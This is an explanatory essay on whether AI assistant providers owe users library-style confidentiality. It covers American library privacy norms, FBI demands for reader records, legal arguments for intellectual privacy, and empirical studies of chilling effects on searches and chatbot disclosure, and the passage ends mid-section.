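# Confidentiality of questions and reading in AI assistants: the comparison with library records

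## How libraries protect reader records, and what AI assistants record

American libraries treat what a person reads, borrows and asks about as confidential. Librarians do not discuss it with outsiders, keep as little of it on file as they can, and give it to the police only when the law compels them. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask it many questions they might once have asked at a reference desk, and the company that runs it (the provider) usually has a written copy of both question and answer. Whether providers owe their users the same confidentiality depends partly on what the library rule requires in practice and partly on what records remain after an assistant answers.

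A reader record is any record that links a person to what they read, borrowed, bought, searched for or asked about, such as a loan slip or a list of web searches. A chat record is the stored text of a user's questions and the assistant's answers, plus uploaded files and account data.

### Privacy, confidentiality, anonymity and privilege

These four terms are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman has found a lump in her breast and wants to read about cancer.

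The American Library Association, the main professional body of American librarians, defines privacy in its *Privacy and Confidentiality Q&A* as the freedom to look into any subject without anyone else examining one's interests. The association does not promise that readers will go unseen in the building. A neighbour may recognise a reader without learning what she came to read.

Confidentiality begins when somebody else holds information about a reader. If a reader borrows a book, or asks a librarian to help her find it, the library learns something about her. To protect her privacy, the library has a duty not to pass that information on or use it for other purposes.

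A library patron is anonymous if nobody can connect her question with her. If she phones the reference desk without giving her name, the librarian knows what she asked but not who she is, and so can reveal little about her. The question itself may still contain enough detail to identify her.

Legal privilege keeps certain communications out of evidence even when a court could otherwise demand them. If she tells her lawyer about the lump while taking advice on a claim against her employer, the employer's lawyers ordinarily cannot make her lawyer repeat it. The loan record has no such protection, so a court can order the library to produce it. Because library records are confidential but not privileged, treating chats like library records would protect them much less than treating them like talks with a lawyer.

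### The library norm

*The Evolution of Privacy within the American Library Association, 1906–2002* (Witt, 2017) describes a lack of regard for patron confidentiality in the early twentieth century and traces the norm of protecting it to the association's 1939 code of ethics. Article XI of the code obliged librarians "to treat as confidential any private information obtained through contact with library patrons". The reason for the rule is less clear. *The Freedom to Inquire* (Nasrulai) connects the 1939 principles with a panic over anarchists, but Witt places that fear decades earlier, when librarians were doing little to protect patrons.

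The association's first policy specifically on the confidentiality of library records came later. According to C. James Schmidt, who had testified to Congress for the association, it resulted from a request in about 1970, when federal agents asked the Milwaukee Public Library for the names of people who had borrowed books on explosives. His account appears in a note that Warren (1996) circulated as *FBI surveillance of library patrons*.

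The Library Bill of Rights, a separate statement of principles also from 1939, had no article on privacy until the association's council added one in January 2019. Under Article VII, all people "possess a right to privacy and confidentiality in their library use", whatever their origin, age, background or views (*New Library Bill of Rights Provision Recognizes and Defends Library Users’ Privacy*, 2019).

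The American Library Association's *Privacy*, an interpretation of the Library Bill of Rights that the association's council last amended in June 2025, sets out how far the duty of confidentiality reaches. The duty covers "information sought or received" as well as anything a person consulted or borrowed, and the association's list of examples begins with reference questions and interviews. Reference interviews matter more than loans for a comparison with AI assistants, because they are conversations in which a person tells a stranger what they need to know and often why.

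In practice, the norm means that libraries should collect only the personal data that a stated purpose requires, keep it for the shortest time they can, and leave all nonessential collection off until the user turns it on. The association's Q&A specifically warns staff against gathering data "just in case".

A library needs to know who has a book only until it is returned, so the software then removes the borrower's name from the loan record. Schmidt reported in 1996 that virtually all automated systems did this, though he would not guarantee that a forensic specialist could never recover the name. Nasrulai notes that some libraries now save borrowing histories for readers who opt in and delete them for everyone else.

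When police ask for reader records, staff should consult the library's management and lawyers and release records only under a valid court order or other legal process. Staff should retrieve the records themselves, because officers who search the system may see the records of people whom the order does not cover. Forty-eight states protect library records by statute, and the attorneys general of the other two have issued opinions to the same effect.

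The American Library Association considers it inappropriate for staff to monitor what people read, but it tells them to report illegal behaviour that they observe. Under its guidance, a library may also volunteer security camera footage of a crime to the police, provided that the images do not reveal anyone's use of particular materials.

Many libraries fall short of this standard. *Patron Privacy Protections in Public Libraries*, a focus-group study of 33 library IT professionals, cites an earlier survey of more than 700 librarians, library staff and administrators, in which about a quarter said their library had no dedicated policy on patron privacy. Outside companies also run many of the e-book services and computer systems, so librarians no longer have sole control over some reader records. The profession sets this standard for itself, and it would be unfair to hold AI providers to it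 while assuming that every library meets it.

### The Library Awareness Program

In June 1987 an FBI agent visited a library at Columbia University and asked the staff to watch for users "hostile to the United States" and report them to the Bureau. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *New York Times Exposes FBI Library Awareness Program*, a librarian told the American Library Association, which took the story to the New York Times. The newspaper ran it on the front page on 18 September.

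The visit was part of an FBI counterintelligence effort called the Library Awareness Program. Henderson told librarians that autumn, in *Washington Hotline*, that agents had asked academic libraries for the names of foreign students and the subjects of their searches. The Los Angeles Times article *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI* counted at least 25 libraries where staff reported approaches. Agents asked them to look out for "suspicious-looking persons" keenly interested in subjects such as robotics or superconductivity, and sometimes to turn over loan records, which was illegal in 38 states. At the University of California, Los Angeles, two agents asked what a visiting Russian student had been doing in the engineering library, where the student had spent much time at the photocopier. The staff told them nothing. The university had a confidentiality policy, and in any case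 the librarian did not recognise the student's photograph.

The FBI had a reason for its interest. In 1986 it had arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had recruited a graduate student to collect unclassified technical material from university libraries. College & Research Libraries News reported in its *Washington Hotline* that James Geer, who ran the Bureau's intelligence division, told a House subcommittee that librarians might usefully notice, for example, an agricultural attaché who asks about pulse power, a form of energy used in radar. Such an attaché might well be a spy. But librarians testified that agents also made general visits and asked what people with "foreign sounding names" were reading. Everything on those shelves was unclassified and open to the public.

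The association wrote to its members urging them to refuse. On 13 July 1988, its council passed a resolution calling for the program to stop at once. Geer testified the same day and told the subcommittee that the Bureau intended to keep seeking information from librarians. Two organisations that had sued for the FBI's files, People for the American Way and the National Security Archive, knew of no librarian or clerk who had cooperated.

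The Los Angeles Times reported in *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes* that files later released by the FBI included a February 1989 memo about checks on 266 people. The Bureau had wanted to find out whether a Soviet campaign was behind the criticism of the program. A spokesman would not say whether the program still existed. Schmidt credited the affair with raising the number of states with library confidentiality statutes from 38 to 46.

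### The Connecticut letter

FBI agents in the 1980s had mostly asked for help, but in 2005 the Bureau demanded records. On 13 July, two agents brought a national security letter to George Christian, the director of Library Connection, a consortium that ran a shared computer system for 27 libraries around Hartford, Connecticut. A national security letter is a written order for customer records that the FBI can issue in terrorism and espionage investigations without going to a judge. At that time, every letter came with a permanent ban on telling anyone about it.

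In *Testimony of George Christian*, Christian (2007) later told a Senate subcommittee that the letter demanded all subscriber information of "any person or entity related to" one internet address during a 45-minute period on 15 February, five months before the letter. The address belonged to a router in one of the libraries and did not identify the individual computers behind it. After five months, the library could not find out who had used which computer. Christian and his colleagues therefore understood the demand to cover the information they held on every patron of that library. The limited records kept the FBI from obtaining a single user's name, but they also widened a request about one person to include everyone who used the library.

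The FBI's *Response To ACLU Statement On Connecticut National Security Letter Case* (2006) describes a much narrower inquiry. The FBI said it wanted to identify someone who had used a library computer to send information about a possible terrorist threat, and that it had no interest in reading lists. Both accounts may well be right, since the FBI's concerns its purpose and the other concerns the wording of its letter.

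Christian told the agent that he had reason to believe such letters were unconstitutional and wanted to speak to a lawyer. He and the three librarians on the consortium's executive committee decided not to comply, and in August the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on their behalf. They were not allowed to attend their own hearing in case someone recognised them, so they watched it on closed-circuit television from a locked room in another city. The judge ruled that the permanent gag violated the Constitution and found no compelling security reason for it in the government's evidence. The government appealed, which kept the gag in force while Congress debated renewing the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that had widened the use of these letters. The gag remained even after newspapers found the consortium's name in carelessly redacted court papers.

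President Bush signed the renewal on 9 March 2006. A few weeks later the government dropped the gag order, and a few weeks after that the FBI withdrew its demand. The librarians never handed over the records, as the ACLU reported in *Government Drops Demand for Library Records*.

Librarians remember this as a victory, and it was a limited one. O'Connor (2008), the federal prosecutor whose office had defended the government, maintained in *Questions Submitted by U.S. Senator Russell D. Feingold* that the case had tested only the gag, and that nobody in the litigation had disputed the FBI's right to issue the letter or the recipients' duty to answer it. Christian said the committee had gone to the ACLU seeking more than that: an injunction that would free the consortium from complying, and a ruling that the use of such letters was unconstitutional. The ruling they won concerned the gag, and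 the FBI dropped its demand before any court had decided whether the librarians had to comply. O'Connor credited the librarians with an integral part in Congress's 2006 changes to the gag rules, but Christian thought those changes inadequate. He testified that under the revised law the FBI could still send a letter to any library that offered internet access, which meant nearly all of them.

The FBI complained that the refusal had slowed its work on a threat that turned out to be empty, and argued that the delay could have been dangerous if the threat had been real. The four wanted a judge to review police demands for reader records. Christian told the senators, "We are not talking about absolute patron privacy," and the ACLU said that the four might have complied with a similar demand if a judge had approved it.

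### One question, from screen to server

Suppose the woman with the lump asks an AI assistant instead. She types that her mother and aunt both had breast cancer, asks how worried she should be, and attaches a scan report. Her message and the report follow much the same route in most services.

The app sends her words and the file to the provider's servers. If she has signed in, they arrive under an account that the provider can usually link to an email address, and often to a phone number or payment card. The provider also receives the time, her IP address and some information about her device. It could identify her by name in seconds, though she may feel anonymous because she sees no other person.

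Software on the server then assembles the full input for the language model, the part of the system that generates text. It puts the provider's standing instructions before her question, adds the earlier turns of the conversation and the contents of the scan report, and may add notes from previous chats. The model retains none of this input after it produces an answer, which is why Zweifel-Keegan calls language models "stateless" in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals. The app built around the model stores whatever is kept from the conversation.

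The app also keeps records in several places. It saves the question and answer in her chat history so she can reopen them. If the service has a memory feature, it may also convert parts of the exchange into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find stored passages close in meaning to a new question. If she asks about life insurance months later, the software could retrieve her question about the lump. Zweifel-Keegan warns that information stored in this form can be hard to delete. The service may also log steps she never sees, including the intermediate text the system generates while working towards its answer. A rule that covered only "inputs" and "outputs" might not apply to these records.

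Providers also run programs that score conversations for signs of, say, planned violence or suicide. A high score may block the answer or send the conversation to an employee or contractor to read. Staff may read other chats to judge the quality of the answers.

Finally, the provider may use the chat to train later models, depending on its terms and her settings. The model does not change as it answers her. Her words can influence a later version only if the provider keeps them and selects them for training. Daignault, Lim and Ferri (2026) write in *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a model incorporates users' prompts into its data set to answer other users better, which makes the process sound more immediate than it is.

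The library would have had no record if she had read at a table, and if she had borrowed a book, it would have kept the title next to her name only until she returned it. The AI provider has her family history, her scan and her fears in her own words. An ordinary chat has no equivalent of returning the book, so the record stays until she deletes it or the provider deletes it on its own schedule, unless she used a temporary mode where the service has one. Daignault and colleagues worry that people who use AI tools on library computers will make the natural mistake of assuming that their questions get the same confidentiality as a question to the staff.

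### What a confidentiality norm would govern

A norm of this kind bears on three decisions: what the provider stores, whom it tells, and how the assistant itself behaves.

Storage comes first in practice, because nobody can demand, leak or misread a record that does not exist. Library software resolves the question of storage by deleting the borrower's name. An AI provider has to decide whether to keep the scan report after the conversation ends, and whether to keep it linked to an account.

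The woman's question could reach a detective with a warrant, a lawyer in a civil suit, a contractor checking answers or, if the provider sells advertising, the systems that choose which ads to show her. The provider could also send it to the authorities without being asked. The Connecticut librarians were resisting a demand, whereas the agents at Columbia wanted library staff to watch readers and report to them unprompted.

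The assistant's conduct is better compared with a librarian's than with a book's, because a book cannot react to its reader. The American Library Association expects library staff to avoid inferring things about people from their library use, and to use anything they learn while helping someone only for that purpose. An assistant with a memory could mention the lump a month later, while the woman is sharing her screen with her employer.

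## The argument from intellectual freedom

Librarians keep reader records confidential because they believe that people read and think less freely when somebody is watching. Two American law professors built a legal argument on that belief: Julie Cohen (1996), in *A Right to Read Anonymously*, and Neil Richards (2008), in *Intellectual Privacy*. In outline it runs as follows:

1. People need to explore ideas before they hold them or say them aloud.
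2. They explore less when someone keeps a record that others may judge.
3. Whoever holds that record can prevent the loss or cause it.
4. The holder therefore owes the reader confidentiality, and anyone who wants an exception has to justify it.

Both professors were writing about American constitutional law, long before ChatGPT existed. Their constitutional argument applies poorly to private companies, but most of the rest of their case does not depend on it.

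### Reading as half of speech

Cohen was responding to new "copyright management" systems that publishers were developing for works sold online. In her example, she buys a collection of essays, and code in the file sends the publisher a notice identifying the essay each time she opens one. The same code could charge her separately for browsing, printing and copying. A bill before Congress would have penalised tampering with such systems, even by readers who had paid and only wanted to keep their names out of the publisher's database.

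Cohen argues that opinions are responses to things people have heard or read, so a person with no access to what others have said "would literally have nothing to say". She compares two people with views on Hillary Clinton. One has spent months reading Rush Limbaugh's bulletins about "femi-nazis", and the other has read newspaper columns and scholarship on feminism. The First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech, protects both equally once they speak. Cohen concludes that it should also protect the reading that shaped their views. Otherwise people will avoid controversial subjects, where public debate matters most. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful reading, asking or speaking for fear of being watched or punished.

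She adds that a list of what someone has read reveals a lot about them. Marketers pay for profiles of readers because the profiles show their tastes and beliefs. She thinks readers should be as free to withhold that information as pamphleteers are to leave their pamphlets unsigned.

### The Supreme Court cases

In 1996 no Supreme Court decision had recognised a right to read anonymously. Cohen argued for one by combining cases about the mail, pornography, cable television and political organising.

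The nearest case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office was holding back mail that it classed as communist propaganda and delivering it only to people who asked for it. Although the material was not banned, the Court struck down the rule because having to ask was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect". The justices accepted that people may give up reading something merely because an official will know.

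In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court ruled that a state could not make it a crime to keep obscene material at home, though it could regulate its sale. Justice Marshall described a right to satisfy one's "intellectual and emotional needs" in private and to be free from "state inquiry into the contents of" one's library. Later decisions confined this right to the home and did not protect people who imported or transported obscene material for their own use. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish even private possession of child pornography. *Stanley* is therefore hard to apply to a question that someone types at home and a company stores on its servers.

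*Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996) concerned a law that made cable companies put "patently offensive" programmes on a separate channel and open it only to customers who asked in writing. The Court struck this down too, partly because customers might fear for their reputations if the list of names became public. Justice Thomas, in dissent, called this fear "pure hyperbole", since the statute already had privacy provisions. If he was right, a dependable promise of confidentiality is enough to prevent that fear, and the company may keep its list.

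Other cases kept investigators away from people's ideas and associates. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Court held that the power to investigate lobbying did not extend to demanding the names of people who had bought political literature to distribute. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), it stopped a state attorney general from questioning a professor about the contents of his lectures. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), it protected the membership list of a civil rights organisation. Cohen regards reading as a form of intellectual association, and she thinks readers have a stronger claim than members. A membership list is a more accurate guide to people's views than a reading record, because people join groups they agree with but may read a book because they detest it.

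The one case she found that involved library records, *Brown v. Johnston* (1983), went against her argument. Iowa's highest court summarily rejected a First Amendment challenge to a prosecutor's subpoena for circulation records, citing the public interest in effective law enforcement. Colorado's Supreme Court later gave a bookshop's customers more protection in the Tattered Cover case. Her right to read anonymously was a proposal about how the law should develop, since a judge could accept every Supreme Court decision on her list and still order a library to hand over its records.

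### Richards's four elements

Richards uses "intellectual privacy" to mean protection from surveillance or interference while people read, think and form ideas. He argues that this kind of privacy supports free speech, because people who want to say something interesting need room to develop it before they say it publicly. Lawyers often see privacy and free speech as in conflict, since a privacy rule stops somebody from passing on information.

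Richards's theory has four elements. Freedom of thought is at the centre, and from it he derives protection for private space, the right to read and confidential communications. The woman who has found a lump may believe anything about her chances, however foolish, without answering to anyone. She needs somewhere to be alone with the thought, and she needs to read about lumps without anyone recording the titles. She may then want to tell her sister what she fears and trust her not to repeat it. If she consults an AI assistant, she thinks in writing, reads and confides in the same exchange, probably at home, so one chat record can expose what the four protections would otherwise cover separately.

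Cohen wants anonymity for readers, while the fourth of Richards's elements is confidentiality. A library can offer both, but an AI provider that requires an account offers confidentiality at most.

### Whether thinking needs privacy

Few people research a subject before they talk about it, an objection Cohen anticipates. She answers that all speech responds to earlier speech of some sort, however poor. That is true, but so broad that it could cover all of life, since a walk through a poor neighbourhood can change someone's politics as much as a book can. She does not think the First Amendment can protect everything a person does and sees, so she singles out listening, reading and viewing fixed images.

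AI assistants make it harder to separate inquiry from other uses. A question about a lump in the body is clearly inquiry, while a request to tidy a spreadsheet is closer to office work. But a provider cannot tell them apart without examining the chats, so a rule that protects inquiry has to cover nearly all of them.

People also develop ideas with others. Students try out half-formed views in seminars, and a view that nobody has challenged may be weaker for it. This is compatible with the argument from intellectual freedom, which requires only that some thinking happen in private and that the thinker choose when to share it. The argument does not establish how much privacy is enough.

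A greater difficulty is that both authors justify the privacy of readers largely by what it contributes to free expression, and a frightened patient's question about a lump has little to do with public debate. Justice Marshall's phrase about intellectual and emotional needs fits her much better than the concern for open debate in *Lamont*, as does Cohen's further claim that people form their identities partly through what they read. A provider that relied on public debate alone would have more reason to protect questions about communism than questions about cancer, even though the questions about cancer seem to deserve more protection.

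### Readers with nothing to hide

Surveys and experiments are needed to determine how much people change their behaviour when someone keeps a record. A common reply to the argument from intellectual freedom is that people with nothing to hide lose nothing from such records.

Cohen partly agrees. Most readers usually want ordinary material for reasons that would not embarrass them, and they will not care who knows. The loss falls on the minority who do care and stop reading, and on everyone who would have learned something from them.

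A record can also hurt people who have nothing to hide, because it can mislead. Cohen says she might read *The Turner Diaries*, a novel that white supremacists admire, for purely scholarly reasons. A loan slip would show the title but not the reason. A chat record is more likely to contain the reason, which may clear the reader or give a suspicious stranger more to misread.

Readers also do not decide what counts as something to hide. Under its Library Awareness Program, the FBI took an interest in people who read unclassified material on robotics and superconductivity. A reader in 1987 could hardly have known that these subjects looked suspicious.

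### What the holder of the record owes

The US Justice Department once subpoenaed Google for every search query users had entered during a two-month period and every internet address its search engine could reach. Google refused. In January 2006 the department asked a court in California for an order, by then seeking a random sample of a million addresses instead of all of them, as an excerpt from Richards's later book in Salon (2015) recounts. Google was able to resist on its users' behalf, but the department could demand their queries only because Google had kept them.

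Being able to prevent a loss does not by itself create a duty to prevent it, so the argument needs another premise. The best candidate is that the provider invites the question, earns money from people's willingness to ask, and stores the answer, after which the user can do little to protect herself. Librarians accepted the duty as part of their profession, and *Intellectual Freedom and Privacy*, by Richards and Cornwell, describes the library as a place where law and professional norms together protect readers. An AI provider's promises are mostly in terms of service that the provider wrote and can change.

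The First Amendment does not protect readers from monitoring by private companies, because it binds only the government. Cohen concedes that a publisher does not violate it by monitoring its own readers. Her constitutional objection was to the bill, which would have had the state punish readers for protecting themselves.

The argument is much stronger when the government keeps the log. Carver, in *The Right to Read Anonymously*, applies it to PACER, the online system for US federal court records. Users must give their name, date of birth, address and credit card, and their quarterly statements list every document they have read. Carver concludes that the system is unconstitutional. A user of a commercial AI assistant has no such constitutional claim against the provider, though she may have one against police who demand her chats, or against a public university that runs an assistant for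 its students.

Against companies, then, the argument has to be an ethical one or a case for legislation. Cohen proposed a federal statute that would have required publishers to offer an anonymous way to pay. If a reader revealed her name by paying with a credit card, the publisher would have had to destroy the identifying information as soon as the payment was complete, and could not have used it for anything else without her express agreement.

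A company might object that such a law restricts its own freedom of speech. Richards replies in his book *Intellectual Privacy* (2015) that speech and privacy rarely conflict and that protecting people's data is not censorship. Cohen considers a narrower objection, that a publisher has a right not to speak to strangers. She accepts it for works meant for a limited audience, such as religious texts that a church reserves for its members. When a work is on sale to everybody, the publisher wants the reader's name only for its records, and she thinks the reader should win. General-purpose AI assistants belong in this second category because they are on sale to everybody.

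### Users who agreed to the terms

Providers tell users in their terms what they collect, and users click to accept. On this view, the woman with the lump agreed to let the company keep a record in exchange for an answer, and she could have gone elsewhere if she disliked the terms.

Cohen devotes part of her article to this objection. She argues that a single reader cannot bargain with a publisher's software, because the software is meant to eliminate individual bargaining. She adds that "[t]he act of bargaining negates the goal of concealment," since a reader who tried would have to come forward and say what she wanted kept secret.

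Readers can still refuse to buy, but Cohen expects too few to do so. People find it hard to put a value on anonymity in the abstract, and it does not seem worth any trouble for an ordinary day's reading. Refusing also becomes harder as more publishers adopt the same terms. Anonymity, like clean air, is hard to supply to some people and withhold from others, because a reader who had to show she was entitled to it would first have to identify herself.

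Readers could organise, but each would gain little, so most would leave the work to someone else. Publishers are fewer and have more at stake. Cohen contrasts readers and publishers with the cattle ranchers of Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over stray animals by custom rather than in court. The ranchers could rely on custom because they would deal with each other for years. A reader who wants one book is more like a tourist driving through the county, with no say in the local rules.

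Most of this applies to AI providers, whose terms are as standardised as any publisher's. But users have some choices that her reader lacked. They can switch to a temporary mode where the service has one, choose another provider, or run a smaller model on their own computer, which leaves no record with a provider. Those options make it harder to say that nobody can refuse. However, they mainly help people who know in advance which questions they will want to keep private, and the woman may have signed up for help with recipes a year before she found the lump.

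Cohen's statute would have let readers consent to particular uses, and even sign a general waiver, provided that they could revoke it. But she rejects treating consent to one use as consent to another. In her example, an HIV-positive lover of classical music who asks a publisher to tell him about new recordings should not thereby lose the right to read about AIDS anonymously. By the same reasoning, a user who lets an assistant remember her favourite recipes has not agreed to let it remember her medical scan.

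### Inquiry that prepares harm

The law sometimes makes speakers identify themselves because speech can defame or harass. Cohen sees no such reason to identify readers, since "the mere act of reading cannot injure". Cohen is right that the act itself injures nobody, but a person can read about poisons in order to poison somebody.

She accepts that reading habits may occasionally matter to a criminal investigation and that a complete ban on police access is not feasible, but she wants a demanding procedure that puts the burden on whoever seeks access. The police would need a court order based on probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Parties to a civil lawsuit would have to show a compelling need, and the reader would get notice and a chance to object.

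Her reasoning, however, concerns published works, and she defends strict protection partly by arguing that reading them has no necessary connection with conduct. A man who asks an AI assistant which household chemicals are toxic is in much the same position as a library reader. If he adds that he means to put one in his wife's tea, he has connected his question to conduct. The case for protecting his reading gives little support to keeping that statement secret, though it does not follow that the provider should scan everyone's chats to find it.

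### Advertising, staff and training

If chat records were confidential only against the government, the provider could still do as it liked with them. Cohen thinks such limited protection is inadequate, because collecting the information can deter people from reading freely even if it never leaves the company. She imagines a man with HIV who buys a book on coping with AIDS. The publisher soon sends him marketing for similar titles, along with promotions that suggest it has a fairly complete picture of his interests. The privacy statutes of the time would not have prevented this, because they mostly restricted disclosure to outsiders, and no one outside the company had learned anything.

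Richards (2013) likewise treats government and corporate surveillance as parts of one problem, even for people who worry more about the government. In an interview with The Christian Science Monitor, *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated*, he objected that advertising companies had begun sorting people by their reading habits without public debate, and called for a federal law against tracking people who opt out.

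The argument applies to advertising. An advertisement prompted by the question about the lump would show the woman, and perhaps anyone else looking at her screen, that the company had used her question. It would also influence what she read next. The advertisement would therefore involve both observation and interference, and Richards defines intellectual privacy as protection from both.

The provider's staff are a less clear case. A librarian who answers a question learns what the reader wants to know, but nobody considers this a breach because the librarian learns it in order to help. A contractor who reads the same exchange a week later to grade the answer is serving the company's purposes, and is one more person who may judge the user. Removing the user's name reduces the harm, though details such as a scan report and a family history may still identify her.

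The argument is weakest when applied to training. If software uses a chat to adjust a later model, but no person reads the chat and the model never repeats it, nobody can judge the user. People might still hold back for fear of being judged, but a clear explanation could correct that. Cohen's rule would forbid training on the chat anyway, unless the user had consented. The concern about judgement supports such a ban mainly for practical reasons. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, and a provider that trains on chats has to keep them, so its staff, hackers or the courts could gain access to them.

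## Evidence that being watched changes what people read and ask

It is hard to show that surveillance stops people from reading something, because researchers can't directly observe what people would have read if nobody had been watching. American judges have long been sceptical of this chilling effect. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (February 2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the feared harm was "too speculative".

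Four months later, on 6 June 2013, the Guardian began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. They described PRISM, a program for collecting data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance was years old, but most people had not known about it, so researchers could estimate the effect of finding out by comparing what people looked up before and after the news.

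### Google searches after the leak

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker made that comparison for Google in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They assembled 282 search terms from words that the Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media, embarrassing subjects suggested by young people at a start-up centre in Massachusetts, and the year's most popular searches. The department's list included harmless words such as "agriculture", so Marthews and Tucker paid almost 6,000 online workers to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. They then tracked weekly searches for the terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners.

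Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent after the leak. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and that decline came from the other countries, not from the United States.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many searches were lost, because Google publishes search volume only as an index from 0 to 100. Some people may also have taken their questions elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker point out that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. But sensitive searches are a small part of all searches, so even a small rival could have handled many of them.

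The press overstated the findings of an earlier version of the paper, reporting that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a blog about statistics in the news, called this "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change. The post also described the change as confined to the United States, but the 2015 version of the paper reports it across countries. The result evidently depended somewhat on the version of the analysis.

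### Wikipedia articles on terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for the same effect on Wikipedia. He added up the monthly views of 48 English-language articles that matched the department's keywords on terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Their combined views fell from an average of about 2.78 million a month before the leak to 2.25 million after it.

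A simple average cannot separate a sudden drop from a slow decline that was already under way, so Penney fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since the leak + error

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the trend before June 2013. The variable "after" is 0 before the leak and 1 from then on, so b₂ measures the sudden change and b₃ the change in the monthly trend.

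With all 48 articles in the model, views dropped immediately by more than 30 per cent and then continued to rise slowly. But the article on Hamas distorted the totals, because readers rushed to it during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014. When Penney left that article out, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. The immediate drop appears either way, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the Hamas article. Leaving it out was reasonable, though the surge in views also suggests that people who badly want to know something will look it up even if someone may be watching.

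Penney then compared the articles that raters had found most sensitive with others that should not worry anybody.

| Articles | Change in views at June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | down 26% |
| Articles on domestic security agencies | down 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction; neither distinguishable from chance |
| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | down 2%, not distinguishable from chance |
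| 26 of the most popular articles | down, not distinguishable from chance |
| All of English Wikipedia | down 15% |

Wikipedia as a whole lost readers that month, so the leak explains at most part of the drop. Penney attributes about 10 percentage points of the drop to the leak, twice the 5 per cent he cites from Marthews and Tucker's study of Google.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may account for some of the rest, since it probably sent people to articles about terrorism that spring. Some of the June decline could be fading interest in the news, which would not show up in traffic to articles about bridges and ports. Marthews and Tucker did control for news coverage, so the two studies are more convincing together than alone.

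Penney also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. He treats their average answer as a sign of avoidance, but it was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint. The typical respondent evidently would not avoid most of the topics. A minority who avoid a topic altogether could still produce a drop of 10 per cent.

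In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker concluded from this research that the debate could move from whether a chilling effect exists to what to do about it. Their conclusion is fair for subjects that people associate with the police or intelligence services, but the evidence on health, sex or money is much more limited.

### What people say they would do

Surveys can reach people whose searches researchers don't see, but they depend on people knowing and reporting their own behaviour. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22 per cent of American adults said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since Snowden's disclosures. Among those who had heard of the surveillance programs, 17 per cent said they had changed their use of search engines that much.

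The numbers are much higher when people predict what they would do. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a March 2014 survey that asked 1,212 American internet users about several hypothetical situations. Of these, 62 per cent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics if they knew the government was monitoring them online, and 75 per cent said a legal threat addressed to them personally would deter them. Younger people and women were more likely to say they would hold back.

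These answers show which threats people fear most, but they don't reliably show how many would act on that fear. The respondents were already living with the surveillance that Snowden had revealed nine months earlier, and many were presumably still writing about whatever they liked.

### What users tell chatbots

Two interview studies from 2026 describe how people decide what to tell an AI assistant. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks.

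Participants told chatbots about diagnoses, trauma, debts and quarrels, often including things they would not tell another person. One described "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse for my honest thought". But another said that anyone who wanted to know their deepest fears could log in and read them.

Participants differed widely in what they knew about data storage, and those who knew a lot were not reliably more worried or more careful. Some took precautions, which included using temporary chats, picking services that needed no account, and preferring Claude because they thought its provider, Anthropic, protected privacy better. One participant had given up on precautions because she reasoned that if the companies were going to use the data anyway, she might as well benefit.

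Such precautions may protect people less than they expect. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, noted that ChatGPT kept even temporary chats for up to 30 days, and that Anthropic had just announced it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out. A user who had chosen Claude for its earlier terms had to notice the change and opt out to keep the same protection.

Users can learn even less about reports to the police. For *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. In these documents, no company disclosed exactly what would lead it to report a user, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. Careful users might therefore avoid many subjects that a company would never report, and more trusting users might not realise that companies make reports at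 all.

Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in Britain who lived with mental health conditions and had used chatbots for support. They liked disclosing things at their own pace and without being judged, and many took responsibility for protecting their own privacy. They considered chatbots unsuitable for trauma, suicidal thoughts and other serious crises, which they thought needed human care. Someone may keep a subject from a chatbot because they doubt it can help, so silence alone is not evidence of a chilling effect.

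Both studies recruited people who already used chatbots for support, so they probably missed anyone frightened away by a news story about chats in court. The researchers also did not compare the later questions of participants they had told about storage or police access with those of participants they had not told, so the interviews cannot show whether that knowledge changes what people ask.

### Why total use can grow while some questions disappear

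One objection is that use of AI assistants keeps growing, even though newspapers have reported on chats being used in court. If the records frightened users, one might expect them to leave.

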